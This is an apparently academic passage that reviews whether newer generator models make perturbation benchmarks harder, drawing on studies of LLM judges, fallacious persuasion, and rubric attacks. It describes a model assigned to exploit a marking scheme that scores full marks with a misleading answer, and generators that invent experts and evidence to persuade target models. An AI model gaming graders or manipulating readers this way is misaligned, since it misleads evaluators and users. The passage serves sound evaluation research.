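Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, compared two generators on two kinds of edits. Their software uses these edits to test models that judge other models' answers. Some edits, such as paraphrasing the question or making the answer more polite, are perturbations in the usual sense and should not change the judge's verdict. Others add a mistake to the answer or leave out something the question asked for, and a good judge should lower the score.

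The generators were Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, and the experiment provides no evidence that either is stronger. For each of three datasets, Kimi K3 chose a list of edits, which both generators then carried out. If each generator had chosen its own edits, one might have chosen easier or harder kinds, and it would have been difficult to separate that effect from how well each generator wrote the same kind of edit. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

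Switching generators changed the rate at which harmless edits flipped a verdict by only 0.5 points on average. It changed the rate at which judges noticed planted mistakes by 7.5 points. The second measure covers two datasets, MT-Bench, which consists of conversations scored from 1 to 10, and the GSM8K mathematics problems:

| Dataset | Judge | Noticed with Qwen 3.8 Max | Noticed with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
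| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 47.4% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The contrast between 0.5 and 7.5 points is real, but it exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of edit. Harmless edits flipped only about 7% of verdicts, while judges noticed about 46% of planted mistakes, so the rate for planted mistakes could change by more points. Relative to the starting rates, the changes were about 7% for harmless edits and 16% for planted mistakes. Also, a program makes a few of the harmless edits by fixed rules, such as swapping the order of two answers, so those edits are the same whichever generator is used.

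The results include a rough noise baseline, because the researchers measured each judge's accuracy on the unedited items separately for each generator. The generator can't affect these items, but accuracy on them still differed between the two runs by 1.3 points on average and by as much as 4 points. A 0.5-point change in how often harmless edits flipped verdicts is therefore no evidence of a difference between the generators. The 14- and 19-point changes on GSM8K are far too large to dismiss as noise.

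The three judges ranked in the same order with both generators on both datasets, but three judges provide only limited evidence that rankings hold when the generator changes. The gaps between their scores changed considerably. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.6 Luna grew from 7.5 to 12.7 points, and its lead over Gemma grew from 38.6 to 58.4. Kimi K3's mistakes were easier for the two stronger judges to notice, but not for Gemma, so adding a constant to all the old scores would not correct them.

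### Text written to mislead

The largest overall change in scores comes from *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, where judges had to tell a correct answer from a flawed one. GPT-4o wrote the original flawed answers to 2,092 questions in medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects. Each contained one of four kinds of error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim, or a missing qualification. A separate run of GPT-4o rated each error's subtlety out of five, and the pipeline rewrote answers that scored below four, up to three times.

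Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote flawed answers for a sample of the items. Claude was a better judge than GPT-4o. On a separate set of items that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made harder, it chose the correct answer 76.3% of the time, compared with 59.7% for GPT-4o.

All seven judges did worse on Claude's flawed answers, by 17.8 points on average, and scores on some individual types of error fell by as much as 40 points. The subtlety ratings were about the same for both generators, so a benchmark maker who compared only these ratings would have missed the large difference in how often the errors fooled judges.

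On the original set, most judges scored above 90% on most of the measures, which suggests that they rarely miss errors of these kinds. The lower scores on Claude's versions show that those high scores depended partly on which generator wrote the errors. Claude's greater skill could explain the drop, but judges would also lose points for choosing "flawed" answers that were actually defensible.

The ranking conclusions held up better. The experiment compared the judges' order on five measures: the four kinds of error, and whether a judge still chose correctly when the two answers swapped places. Four of the five rank correlations were 0.84 or higher, but the one for missing qualifications was 0.25.

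With seven judges, Spearman's rho is 1 − Σd²/56, where d is the number of places a judge moved between the two rankings. A rho of 0.25 means that the squared moves add up to 42, compared with an average of 56 for two unrelated rankings. A typical judge moved about two and a half places, and two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 30% of the time. So the result is almost no evidence that the order on missing qualifications carries over from one generator to the other.

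It's also weak evidence that the order changed. If we treat the seven judges as a sample from a larger group, a rough 95% interval for rho runs from −0.64 to 0.85, which includes the 0.84 found on another measure. The judges' scores on Claude's 50 items were also close together, and with so few items the standard error of a single score can be as large as 7 points. GPT-4o's items separated the judges poorly too. On a selection of its hardest items, scores for missing qualifications ranged over only 14.1 points, while scores for invented facts ranged over 79.9. An order that depends on such small differences would probably change even if GPT-4o wrote a second set.

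Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, also used text written to mislead, but found little change when they swapped generators. They tested how well models write marking schemes for questions that nobody can answer honestly from the evidence supplied. One question demands a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, though the documents supplied contain no prevention trials. A marking scheme by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. Claude Opus, assigned to exploit the scheme, answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such probability scored 36.

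Here, "generator" means the model that writes the misleading answers. The paper calls that model the attacker and uses "generator" for the tested model, which writes the marking scheme. A marking scheme fails if a misleading answer scores at least as well as the honest one and a separate model, the verifier, confirms that the misleading answer breaks the rules of evidence set for that question.

In one check, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 both attacked the same marking schemes, which Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku had written for 45 difficult questions. The two attackers led to the same verdict on 80% of the schemes. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, Sonnet's schemes still failed more often than Opus's, by 18 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 36), and so did Haiku's, by 22 points (4 to 40). These intervals are wide, so Opus's lead could be tiny or very large.

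A second check used 45 marking schemes written by Claude Opus 5. Sixteen failed against Opus's own attacks and 15 failed against GPT-5.5's. Seven verdicts, or about 16%, changed with the generator, as four schemes failed only against Opus's attacks and three failed only against GPT-5.5's. When Qin and colleagues reran their whole procedure on identical marking schemes without changing any model, 3 of 22 verdicts changed, or about 14%. So replacing the generator changed verdicts about as often as rerunning the same one, although 22 schemes give only a rough estimate of the noise.

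The 95% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from −13.3 to +8.9 points, so this check doesn't establish that the two attackers are equally strong. The verdicts matched on 144 of the 150 questions in the broader set, but 124 of the 150 weren't among the difficult 45, and neither attacker succeeded on any of those 124. The matches on those questions are therefore weak evidence of how two successful attackers compare.

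GPT-5.5 was also not an obviously stronger attacker than Claude Opus 5. When the models wrote marking schemes, 15% of GPT-5.5's failed on the broader set, compared with 8% of Opus 5's. The researchers had used Claude Opus's attacks to select the 45 difficult questions, so those attacks had tended to succeed on them. An equally strong new attacker would therefore be expected to do slightly worse on these questions.

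Changing the verifier had a much larger effect. With GPT-5.5's answers and their marks held fixed, 33.3% of the marking schemes failed when Claude Opus 5 was the verifier, 66.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash was, and 75.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol was. If the researchers had changed the attacker and the verifier together, they might have reported that a new generator more than doubled the failure rate.

### An earlier experiment with 18 adversary models

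These results look more reassuring for rankings than the earlier experiment by Phang and colleagues, in which stronger adversary models lowered scores more and changed the ranking of the tested models. But those 18 adversary models only selected existing questions, and selection can change rankings for reasons that don't apply to a generator. Removing questions that are easy for one model can especially disadvantage similar models, and the filter also tended to keep questions where human annotators disagreed about the correct answer. A new generator that rewrites every item removes nothing. If the pipeline then keeps only the rewritten items that a chosen model gets wrong, that selection could cause the same problem.

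### What the results support

Only one of the six newer experiments combined a clearly stronger generator with text written to mislead:

| Experiment | Generators | New one clearly stronger? | Written to mislead? | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Arx and colleagues | GPT-5, then Gemini 3 Pro | No | No | 14 models |
| Hussain and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | 8 models |
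| Canesse and colleagues | Mistral Large, then GPT-4o | No | In part | 4 repair methods on 4 models |
| Hassell and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3 | No | In part | 3 judges |
| Qin and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, then GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | Marking schemes by 4 models |
| *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* | GPT-4o, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | 7 judges |

That experiment was *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, which also found the largest overall change in scores. The generator's strength alone doesn't explain this, since the two generators in *MAWILE* were closer in ability and still produced differences of up to 19 points. The large changes all came from tasks where the generator had to invent an error. Scores moved much less when it only had to reword something, as we'd expect if rewording leaves the generator less freedom.

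For conclusions about score levels, a published score describes both the target and the generator. If a benchmark of misleading text reports that models lose 12 points, these experiments give no reason to expect the same figure with a new generator. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* recommends comparing scores only when the same generator wrote the items. An unchanged average isn't enough to show that the levels hold under a new generator, because in *IDP-Bench* it concealed a 17-point rise on one question.

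The evidence supports the broad ranking of models, since those that were far apart with one generator almost always kept their order with the other. But the tested models often ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes agreement easy to achieve. In all six checks, the team that built the benchmark or tool also ran the comparison, and it would have had less reason to publish the result if its ranking had not held under a new generator.

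The evidence is weakest for comparisons between models with similar scores. Nearly half of the *PatchBench* pairs within 5 points of each other reversed, as did four of the six pairs among the leading models in *IDP-Bench*. Some of these reversals would probably also have happened if the old generator had written a second set of perturbations, as the two sets of GPT-5's security tests suggest. Whatever the cause, a lead of two or three points on one generator's perturbations is poor evidence that one model is more robust than another.

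## Whether more capable models write harder perturbations

A model's general capability is how well it does on other benchmarks, such as exams, mathematics problems and programming tasks. A generator's adversarial strength is the average drop it causes, D(m,G), over a set of targets. The case for refreshing a benchmark with a newer model assumes that adversarial strength rises with general capability.

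It is reasonable to assume that more capable models write harder perturbations. Writing the airliner sentence requires linking thin air to breathing and breathing to oxygen, as people do. A model with more knowledge and better reasoning should find more connections like this. But exams test whether a model can find the right answer, not whether it can anticipate another model's wrong one, as a generator must. A generator's strength also depends on the prompt, the filter and the targets, so the same model can be strong in one pipeline and weak in another. Comparing generators only makes sense for perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged.

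### More persuasive arguments from a reasoning model

Apart from the 17.8-point fall in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, the best evidence for the assumption comes from LoFa, the benchmark of fallacious arguments. Shen and colleagues built it with DeepSeek-R1, then regenerated the arguments for two of the four question sets, NQ1 (multiple-choice) and BoolQ (yes-or-no), with GPT-4, an older and weaker model without R1's training in extended reasoning. The table shows resistance, the percentage of cases in which a target avoided the wrong answer through all three rounds of arguments.

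| Question set | Target | R1's arguments | GPT-4's arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.98 | 53.48 | +5.50 |
| NQ1 | GPT-4 | 72.88 | 84.88 | +12.00 |
| NQ1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89.36 | 94.52 | +5.16 |
| BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.62 | 63.66 | +3.04 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4 | 87.32 | 92.51 | +5.19 |
| BoolQ | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.12 | 82.94 | +3.82 |

Resistance rose in all six comparisons, and the order of the targets stayed the same on both question sets. Some of the changes are large relative to the targets' failure rates. On NQ1, DeepSeek-V3's failure rate fell by about half, from 10.6% to 5.5%. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that R1's specialisation in reasoning makes its arguments more persuasive and manipulative.

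The swap also weakened one of their main findings, that GPT models defer to authority. On NQ1, GPT-4 resisted only 39.2% of R1's appeals to authority, 32 points below its average across the ten fallacies. When GPT-4 wrote the appeals itself, it resisted 74.5%. Appeals to authority were still the fallacy it resisted least, but only by 9 points compared with its average.

The smaller changes in the table are less reliable. Shen and colleagues' main results also include the same targets' resistance to R1's arguments, and those figures differ from the table's by up to 3.8 points. Averaging their separate scores for each fallacy gives a fall of 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, where the table shows a rise of 3.0. On NQ1, two of Llama's ten scores against GPT-4's arguments match the target GPT-4's scores to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying mistake. GPT-4's rise on NQ1 is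 12 or 13 points whichever figures we use.

It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from reasoning ability. DeepSeek-R1 was both writer and annotator, so replacing it throughout the pipeline probably changed the filter too, and a more lenient filter would let weaker arguments through. The two generators may also differ in how freely they invent evidence. In one published example, R1's argument that oxygen isn't the most abundant element in the Earth's crust cites an invented geologist, her testimony to the United Nations and her team's analysis of 10,000 rock samples. A generator that instead wrote "many experts disagree" would be less persuasive but not necessarily less capable.

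Research on persuasion gives the assumption some further support. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were more persuasive than smaller ones, in a single message and over three rounds. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, mostly of models persuading people, and reports that size and reasoning training both predict success, though the benefit of size may level off. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also relates the success of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the capability gap between attacker and target.

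### An eightfold difference between generators in a role-playing game

A comparison of three recent generators fits the assumption less well. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as game masters in a horror role-playing game. A player describes an action, and the game master decides whether it is risky enough to need a dice roll. The rules determine the correct decision, but a player can try to talk the game master out of it.

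GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 test items under the same instructions. Every scenario had a plain statement of the action and three persuasive versions, one with a claim of expertise, one with fake scientific reasoning and one that played down the risk. In one scenario, the player wants to steal a key from a bootlegger's pocket in a crowded bar, and the fake scientific reasoning is that the rhythm of the jazz will mask any tug on the cloth. Experienced players then checked the items and corrected some of them.

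The 22 target models wrongly waived the dice roll for an average of 17.00% of the items Gemini wrote and 2.11% of those GPT-5.4 wrote. The overall average of 9.26% implies about 8.7% for Claude's items. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger generators don't necessarily write harder attacks, and point out that GPT-5.4's attacks were weaker than Claude's.

However, they didn't measure the three generators' general capability. They call GPT-5.4 the most capable GPT generator, but it was the only GPT model they used as a generator. The three models were released within about three months of each other, and the most effective attacks came from Gemini Flash, part of Google's faster, cheaper line. The study is therefore better evidence that generators from the same period can differ greatly in adversarial strength than that more capable generators write weaker attacks.

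Another problem with the comparison is that each generator wrote its own scenarios. Plain statements contain no persuasion, yet targets made mistakes on 6.71% of Gemini's and only 0.34% of GPT-5.4's. Gemini's scenarios were evidently harder, or their correct answers less clear.

We can partly correct for this by subtracting the targets' failure rate on plain statements. The published averages imply that the targets failed on about 20.4% of Gemini's persuasive statements and 2.7% of GPT-5.4's. The subtraction leaves an increase of 13.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for GPT-5.4, so Gemini's persuasion still appears to have had much more effect. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because persuasion has more effect when the decision is already close. For example, a false claim about physics might let a player avoid the roll when jumping a narrow gap between dry roofs, but the same claim would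 probably fail if the gap were wide and the tiles were wet. For a clean comparison, all three generators would have to write statements for the same scenarios.

The more elaborate statements weren't the most effective. Claude's fake scientific arguments averaged 61.7 tokens (words or parts of words), almost twice the length of Gemini's, and relied on terms such as "biomechanically" and "measurable". Gemini's mentioned concrete physical details more often. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) similarly suggests that the style a model learns in fine-tuning may matter more for persuasion than the model's size. In ordinary test-writing, too, the better solver doesn't always write the harder test. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote harder tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was generally better at solving them.

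### Gains that level off with size

Adversarial strength might also rise with capability at first and then level off. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that rank products from written descriptions. A generator wrote a short promotional text for one product, and the researchers scored how far that product moved up the ranking, from 0 for no movement to 1 for a move from last place to first. These texts are perturbations only in a loose sense, because there is no single correct ranking. But they add persuasion to a fixed task, and the researchers gave the same prompt to four generators of different sizes.

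Each row shows the average gains when a different model does the ranking. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini.

| Target (does the ranking) | Qwen2.5-1.5B writes | Llama-3.1-8B writes | Qwen2.5-14B writes | GPT-4o-mini writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
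| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.026 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.065 |

With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the gain tripled between the smallest generator and the 8B one, then stopped rising. The increase of 0.036 is well established (95% interval 0.026 to 0.046), while the difference between the 8B generator's 0.053 and the larger generator's 0.051 is negligible. Even the larger gains are modest, since 0.053 is about half a place in a list of ten products.

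The other two rows make the plateau less certain. With Qwen2.5-14B as the target, the gain kept rising with generator size, and the 14B generator did best, possibly because it was the same model as the target. Llama-3.1-8B was also slightly ahead as the generator when it was the target. Mistral-7B is the fairest of the three targets because it wasn't one of the generators, and with it the gain leveled off. The generators also come from different companies, so size isn't the only difference between them.

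All four generators date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The results suggest that a generator needs some minimum ability to write this kind of text, and that going from 8 to 14 billion parameters adds little. We can't tell from these results what a far more capable model would write.

### Why extra ability may not show

The instructions may limit what a generator can express. If the prompt requires one true sentence that doesn't name the wrong option, a good model may already write sentences close to the best possible. A better model might identify subtler misunderstandings but be unable to use them within those limits.

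Nimase and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to rewrite whole product descriptions under various instructions. When the instruction was just to sound authoritative, the two models achieved similar gains, of 0.083 and 0.093. When a more open-ended instruction included writing a summary for an AI reader, the gain was 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.032 for Qwen. The choice of generator mattered more when the instruction was more open-ended.

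Swapping the generator while keeping the prompt fixed measures only what the new generator can do with instructions written for the old one. If the scores don't change, the new generator may be no stronger, or the prompt may be limiting it. A second comparison that gives both generators a looser prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

A newer model may also refuse to write misleading text, or comply but add a qualification that warns the target. The task can resemble behaviour that AI companies train their models to avoid, particularly when it involves inventing experts or evidence. Panfilov and colleagues note that safety-trained models typically refuse to take part in red-teaming, and they took steps to remove refusals from their comparison. Their results therefore show what models can write, which may be more than a benchmark maker gets from an ordinary request to a public model.

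Refusals can also distort the measured drop. Suppose a generator's perturbations lower scores by 12 points, but the generator refuses one item in ten and the pipeline leaves those items unchanged. If the refused items are otherwise typical, the measured drop is 10.8 points. Removing the refused items avoids this error, but the remaining items then cover only the subjects the generator did not refuse.

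#### Attempts and feedback

A pipeline that tries many perturbations and keeps the best can make up for a weak generator. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of fooling the target, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A weak generator that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. A generator that succeeds 20% of the time but costs four times as much per attempt gets only five attempts for the same money, which gives it a 67% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a question that is still answered correctly after one distraction is often answered correctly after the next, so extra attempts help less than this calculation implies.

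In *GEO-BENCH*, trying many texts and using the target's responses to improve them had a much larger effect than changing the generator. With Llama-3.1-8B as both generator and target, this search raised the gain from 0.053 to 0.179, using an average of 37 texts per product. GPT-4o-mini, writing once without feedback, achieved only 0.042. With the same search, Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.177, so the larger generator again had no advantage.

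Those figures don't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of more attempts. Huang and colleagues tested part of this in the *Breaking Focus* pipeline, where a question counted as successfully perturbed if the target failed every sampled attempt at it. This happened for 59% of questions with the full search, and for 53% when the search ignored the target's success rate in choosing which perturbation to build on. That use of feedback helped only a little, but the search without it still tried many perturbations and used the target's answers to decide which ones to keep.

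Choosing suitable questions made a larger difference. When Huang and colleagues used a trained classifier to pick questions that looked easy to perturb, the success rate rose from 59% to 82%. For any two models they compared, about 82% of questions were perturbable either for both or for neither. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to depend on the question rather than the generator.

Search can also let a weaker generator mislead stronger targets. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored below 50% on questions that Gemma-2-27B had perturbed while searching for distractions that made it answer incorrectly. Some of the distractions that fooled Gemma also fooled the stronger models.

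#### The fit between generator and target

A perturbation may also work better against the model that generated it. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, each model was both the generator and the adversary model, so it searched for distractions that would make it fail. GPT-4o-mini answered 18.5% of the questions correctly with its own distractions and 23.5% with those from GPT-4o, a more capable model from the same company. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model is more aware of its own weaknesses.

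A simpler explanation is that the search kept each model's distractions because that model had failed on them. We would expect GPT-4o-mini to do worse on its own set even if it couldn't target its own weaknesses and GPT-4o was better at writing distractions. The five-point difference could also be noise. If the two sets of answers were independent, each set would need about 500 questions for a difference of this size to be statistically significant.

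Without such a search, a model may do better on material it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write test inputs and score the results, mainly for translation. Each model ranked itself first, even when the others did not. Part of this bias came from the judging and part from the test inputs, because each model tended to write in a uniform style that suited it. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models favour themselves when they generate benchmarks. These were ordinary test questions, not selected to make the model that wrote them fail.

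The evidence for misleading text is mixed. In LoFa, when GPT-4 wrote the text, its own resistance on NQ1 rose by more than twice as much as the other targets' did, which fits the idea that it had an advantage against its own arguments. In *GEO-BENCH*, by contrast, models were slightly more susceptible to promotional text they had written themselves. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction. GPT models made far fewer mistakes on GPT-5.4's statements than on the others (3.5% compared with 19.3%), but so did every other company's models. After adjusting for the strength of each generator and the robustness of each family of targets, failure rates on a family's own attacks were between 0.88 and 1.11 times the expected rate.

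*Breaking Focus* would need to vary the generator and the adversary model independently to separate fit from strength. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini would each write distractions while searching for GPT-4o's mistakes, and again while searching for GPT-4o-mini's, producing four sets of questions. If GPT-4o's distractions were harder in both searches, that would be evidence of greater adversarial strength. The published comparison has only the two sets in which each model searched for its own mistakes, so it can't show whether the more capable model writes harder perturbations.

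## Checking that new perturbations are valid and fair

Scores may fall after a refresh because the new perturbations are harder, or because some of them change a question's correct answer. In the second case, the stored answer is wrong, and a target loses points for answering the perturbed question correctly. Its measured drop, D(m,G), grows in both cases, so the scores alone don't show whether the new generator is stronger or is producing invalid perturbations.

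### How broken items change scores

*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) compared how often two generators make this mistake. Its software rewrites well-known programming problems so that models can't solve them from memory, but the changes aren't designed to mislead. The software picks a setting such as banking or healthcare, gives each input a meaning in that setting and rewrites the problem to match. For example, a problem about the sum and product of a list of numbers becomes one about a patient's health measurements. The original solution should still solve the rewritten problem.

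To filter the new problems, a model checks whether the original and new descriptions mean the same thing and whether the original solution solves the new problem. If either answer is no, the software starts again. A manual check found that 95% of the problems were consistent with the originals when Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the process, but only 83% were when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku ran it. Haiku apparently replaced Sonnet as the filter too, so weaker checking may explain some of the difference. The paper gives no sample size for this comparison. With 60 problems from each model, a 12-point difference would be at the edge of statistical significance.

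Suppose the targets solve 80% of valid items, and every invalid item counts as wrong:

| | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items | 95% | 83% |
| Targets' score | 76.0% | 66.4% |
| Share of wrong answers caused by invalid items | 21% | 51% |

If a benchmark switched its generator from Haiku to Sonnet, scores would rise by 9.6 points with no change in the targets. If the targets scored 84% on the original questions, the measured drop would be 17.6 points with Haiku and 8 with Sonnet. Haiku would look like the stronger adversary because it made more mistakes, although valid perturbations lower scores by only 4 points with either generator.

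In practice, targets sometimes give the stored answer to an invalid item. If v is the share of valid items, a the targets' accuracy on them, and b the share of invalid items that count as right, the score is

S = v × a + (1 − v) × b.

With b at 30%, the two scores are 77.5% and 71.5%, and the gap shrinks to 6 points.

Poor writing can also make an item harder even if its stored answer is still correct. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice questions, reports that, in three question sets, questions with two or more writing flaws were harder. A generator that writes poorly could therefore lower scores without producing more misleading perturbations.

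### A three-stage review

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, measured how much a filter changes the results. Their main target was Jev, a model that returns a decision instead of text, such as one of several options or the probability that a statement is true. They altered 862 questions in up to twelve ways. DeepSeek Flash wrote most of the alterations and used Jev's responses to improve them. This produced 7,802 candidates, which went through three stages of review:

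1. DeepSeek Flash voted three times on whether the stored answer still held, and the majority decided. This removed 890 candidates.
2. Every remaining candidate that had fooled at least one tested model went through a stricter check. For example, this check could count text inserted into the passage the question was about as a change to the answer.
3. If the stricter check found that the answer had changed, GPT-6.1, a model from another company, had to agree before the candidate was removed. The last two stages together removed 1,191.

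A simple rule removed another 135 candidates in which a new "wrong" option repeated the correct one. That left 5,586 items, or 71.6%. The share of Jev's correct decisions that the attacks reversed fell from 55.1% before the review to 46.3% after it, but the effect varied greatly between kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Candidates kept | Decisions reversed before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
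| Flawed argument | 69.3% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 43.0% | 75.9% | 67.4% |
| Wrong options close to the right one | 18.8% | 38.4% | 8.3% |
| Synonyms | 69.5% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| New order of options | 100% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The generator's "irrelevant" background often contained relevant facts, and many of the answer options it wrote to be wrong were correct. After the review, adding options was about as damaging as substituting synonyms, but without it, adding options would have seemed more damaging. Invalid items can therefore change conclusions about which kind of perturbation is more damaging, as well as about the level of performance.

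The share of candidates that pass isn't a good measure of a generator's accuracy, because a lenient filter can also produce a high pass rate. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), 4,473 of 5,673 candidates (about 79%) passed a series of automatic checks. That is a higher share than in *JevAdvBench*, but the perturbations and checks were different.

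### Rechecking only the items that fooled a model

Broken items tend to be among those a model fails, so checking its failures is an efficient way to find them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks from a set of 500. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Of the 138, 59.4% had serious flaws, even though three experts had independently reviewed each task when OpenAI compiled the set. One task's tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, so working programs could still fail.

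The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the experts examined, which were selected based on o3's failures. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500. An audit of failures also misses tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of another set, SWE-Bench Pro, in which engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

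Rechecking only the failures also biases the score, because the recheck can remove a target's wrong answers but never its right ones. Suppose a set has 900 valid items and 100 invalid ones, and the perturbations fool the target on 360 of the valid items and 80 of the invalid ones. The true rate on valid items is 40%, but the unfiltered rate is 44%. Now suppose a strict check catches every invalid item it sees but also wrongly rejects 20% of valid ones:

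| What the strict check covers | Items left | Items that fooled the target | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 440 | 44.0% |
| Only the 440 that fooled the target | 848 | 288 | 34.0% |
| All 1,000 | 720 | 288 | 40.0% |

Checking every item gives the correct estimate despite the mistaken rejections, because they are equally likely for items the target got right and items it got wrong. Checking only the items the target got wrong replaces an overestimate of 4 points with an underestimate of 6.

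Hu and colleagues tried to limit this bias by requiring GPT-6.1 to agree to each removal. If a second opinion reduced the mistaken rejections in the example from 20% to 5%, the rate would be 37.9%. Their recheck also covered items that had fooled any of the tested models, so it included some that Jev had answered correctly. Neither measure removes the bias completely. They also calculated a more cautious rate by counting every removed candidate as a failed attack, which lowers it from 46.3% to 32.3%. Identical reruns changed only 0.17% of Jev's decisions, so the attacks clearly have an effect, but its size depends heavily on how doubtful items are handled in the review.

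A benchmark maker can avoid the problem by having reviewers check a random sample from each generator, without telling them which generator produced an item or how any target answered it. The sample needs to be fairly large, because finding 5 invalid items in a sample of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 11% for the true share of invalid items.

### When the filter is weaker than the generator

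A filter can catch only the errors it has the knowledge to detect. Suppose a generator adds this sentence to the earlier question about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere: "Satellites in low orbit slowly lose height because they strike the thin air up there, which is the part of the atmosphere meant here." Most of the gas at those heights is atomic oxygen, so the correct answer is no longer nitrogen. A filter without this knowledge will pass the item, which will still be scored with nitrogen as the correct answer. Subtle errors like this can penalise the strongest targets most, because a target with the relevant knowledge will answer oxygen and lose the point, while a less knowledgeable one will answer nitrogen and gain it.

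A weak filter can also reject valid items. The airliner sentence is valid, but it might lead the filter to choose oxygen and reject the item because the stored answer is different. The filter would tend to remove the perturbations that mislead it, which may be the hardest ones in the set. A stronger generator could then appear no stronger than the old one because the filter had removed its most effective perturbations.

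Because of this limit, a more accurate generator can leave more errors in the published benchmark. Suppose the old generator changes the correct answer in 20% of its candidates, and the filter catches 90% of these mistakes without rejecting any valid items. About 2.4% of the published items are then invalid. If a better generator makes half as many mistakes, but they are subtle enough that the filter catches only half of them, the invalid share rises to 5.3%.

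In *JevAdvBench*, DeepSeek Flash both wrote most of the candidates and did the first review, so it could easily have missed its own mistakes. To check that review, Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 52 items that had fooled a model and passed the first review. Claude disagreed with DeepSeek's verdict on a quarter of them. It also disagreed with the stricter check on about a quarter, which suggests that errors remain in the final set. However, Claude can also make mistakes, and its labels aren't independent evidence because the researchers had used them to adjust the stricter check's instructions.

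Asking a model to rate how subtle an error is doesn't solve this problem, since such ratings were uninformative in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. Human reviewers have limits too, and the items left after a search for difficult ones may be those people disagree about, as in the study of 18 adversary models.

A stronger generator may therefore need a stronger filter. OpenAI reports that newer models can find benchmark flaws that were previously impractical to look for. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, models investigated the tasks that an automatic screen had flagged, and researchers made the final judgments. This process classified 27.4% of all the tasks as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks found problems that the models had missed, and put the figure at 34.1%.

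If a benchmark maker upgrades the generator and the filter together, a change in scores is harder to interpret unless they also run the new filter on the old perturbations. The filter's effect is then the change in scores on the old perturbations after refiltering, and the generator's effect is the difference in scores between the old and new perturbations that pass the new filter.

### When the generator is also a target

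Perturbations can be valid but unfair if one of the tested models wrote them. *Silencer* traces most of the advantage that models have on their own test questions to wrong answers in the answer key. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to repeat it when tested. On mathematics, a model's score relative to the average of the other models was 0.103 higher on questions it had generated than on a human-written set. When each cause was tested separately, using the model's answers as the key for human-written questions accounted for 0.092, its choice of topics for 0.025, and its writing style for 0.021.

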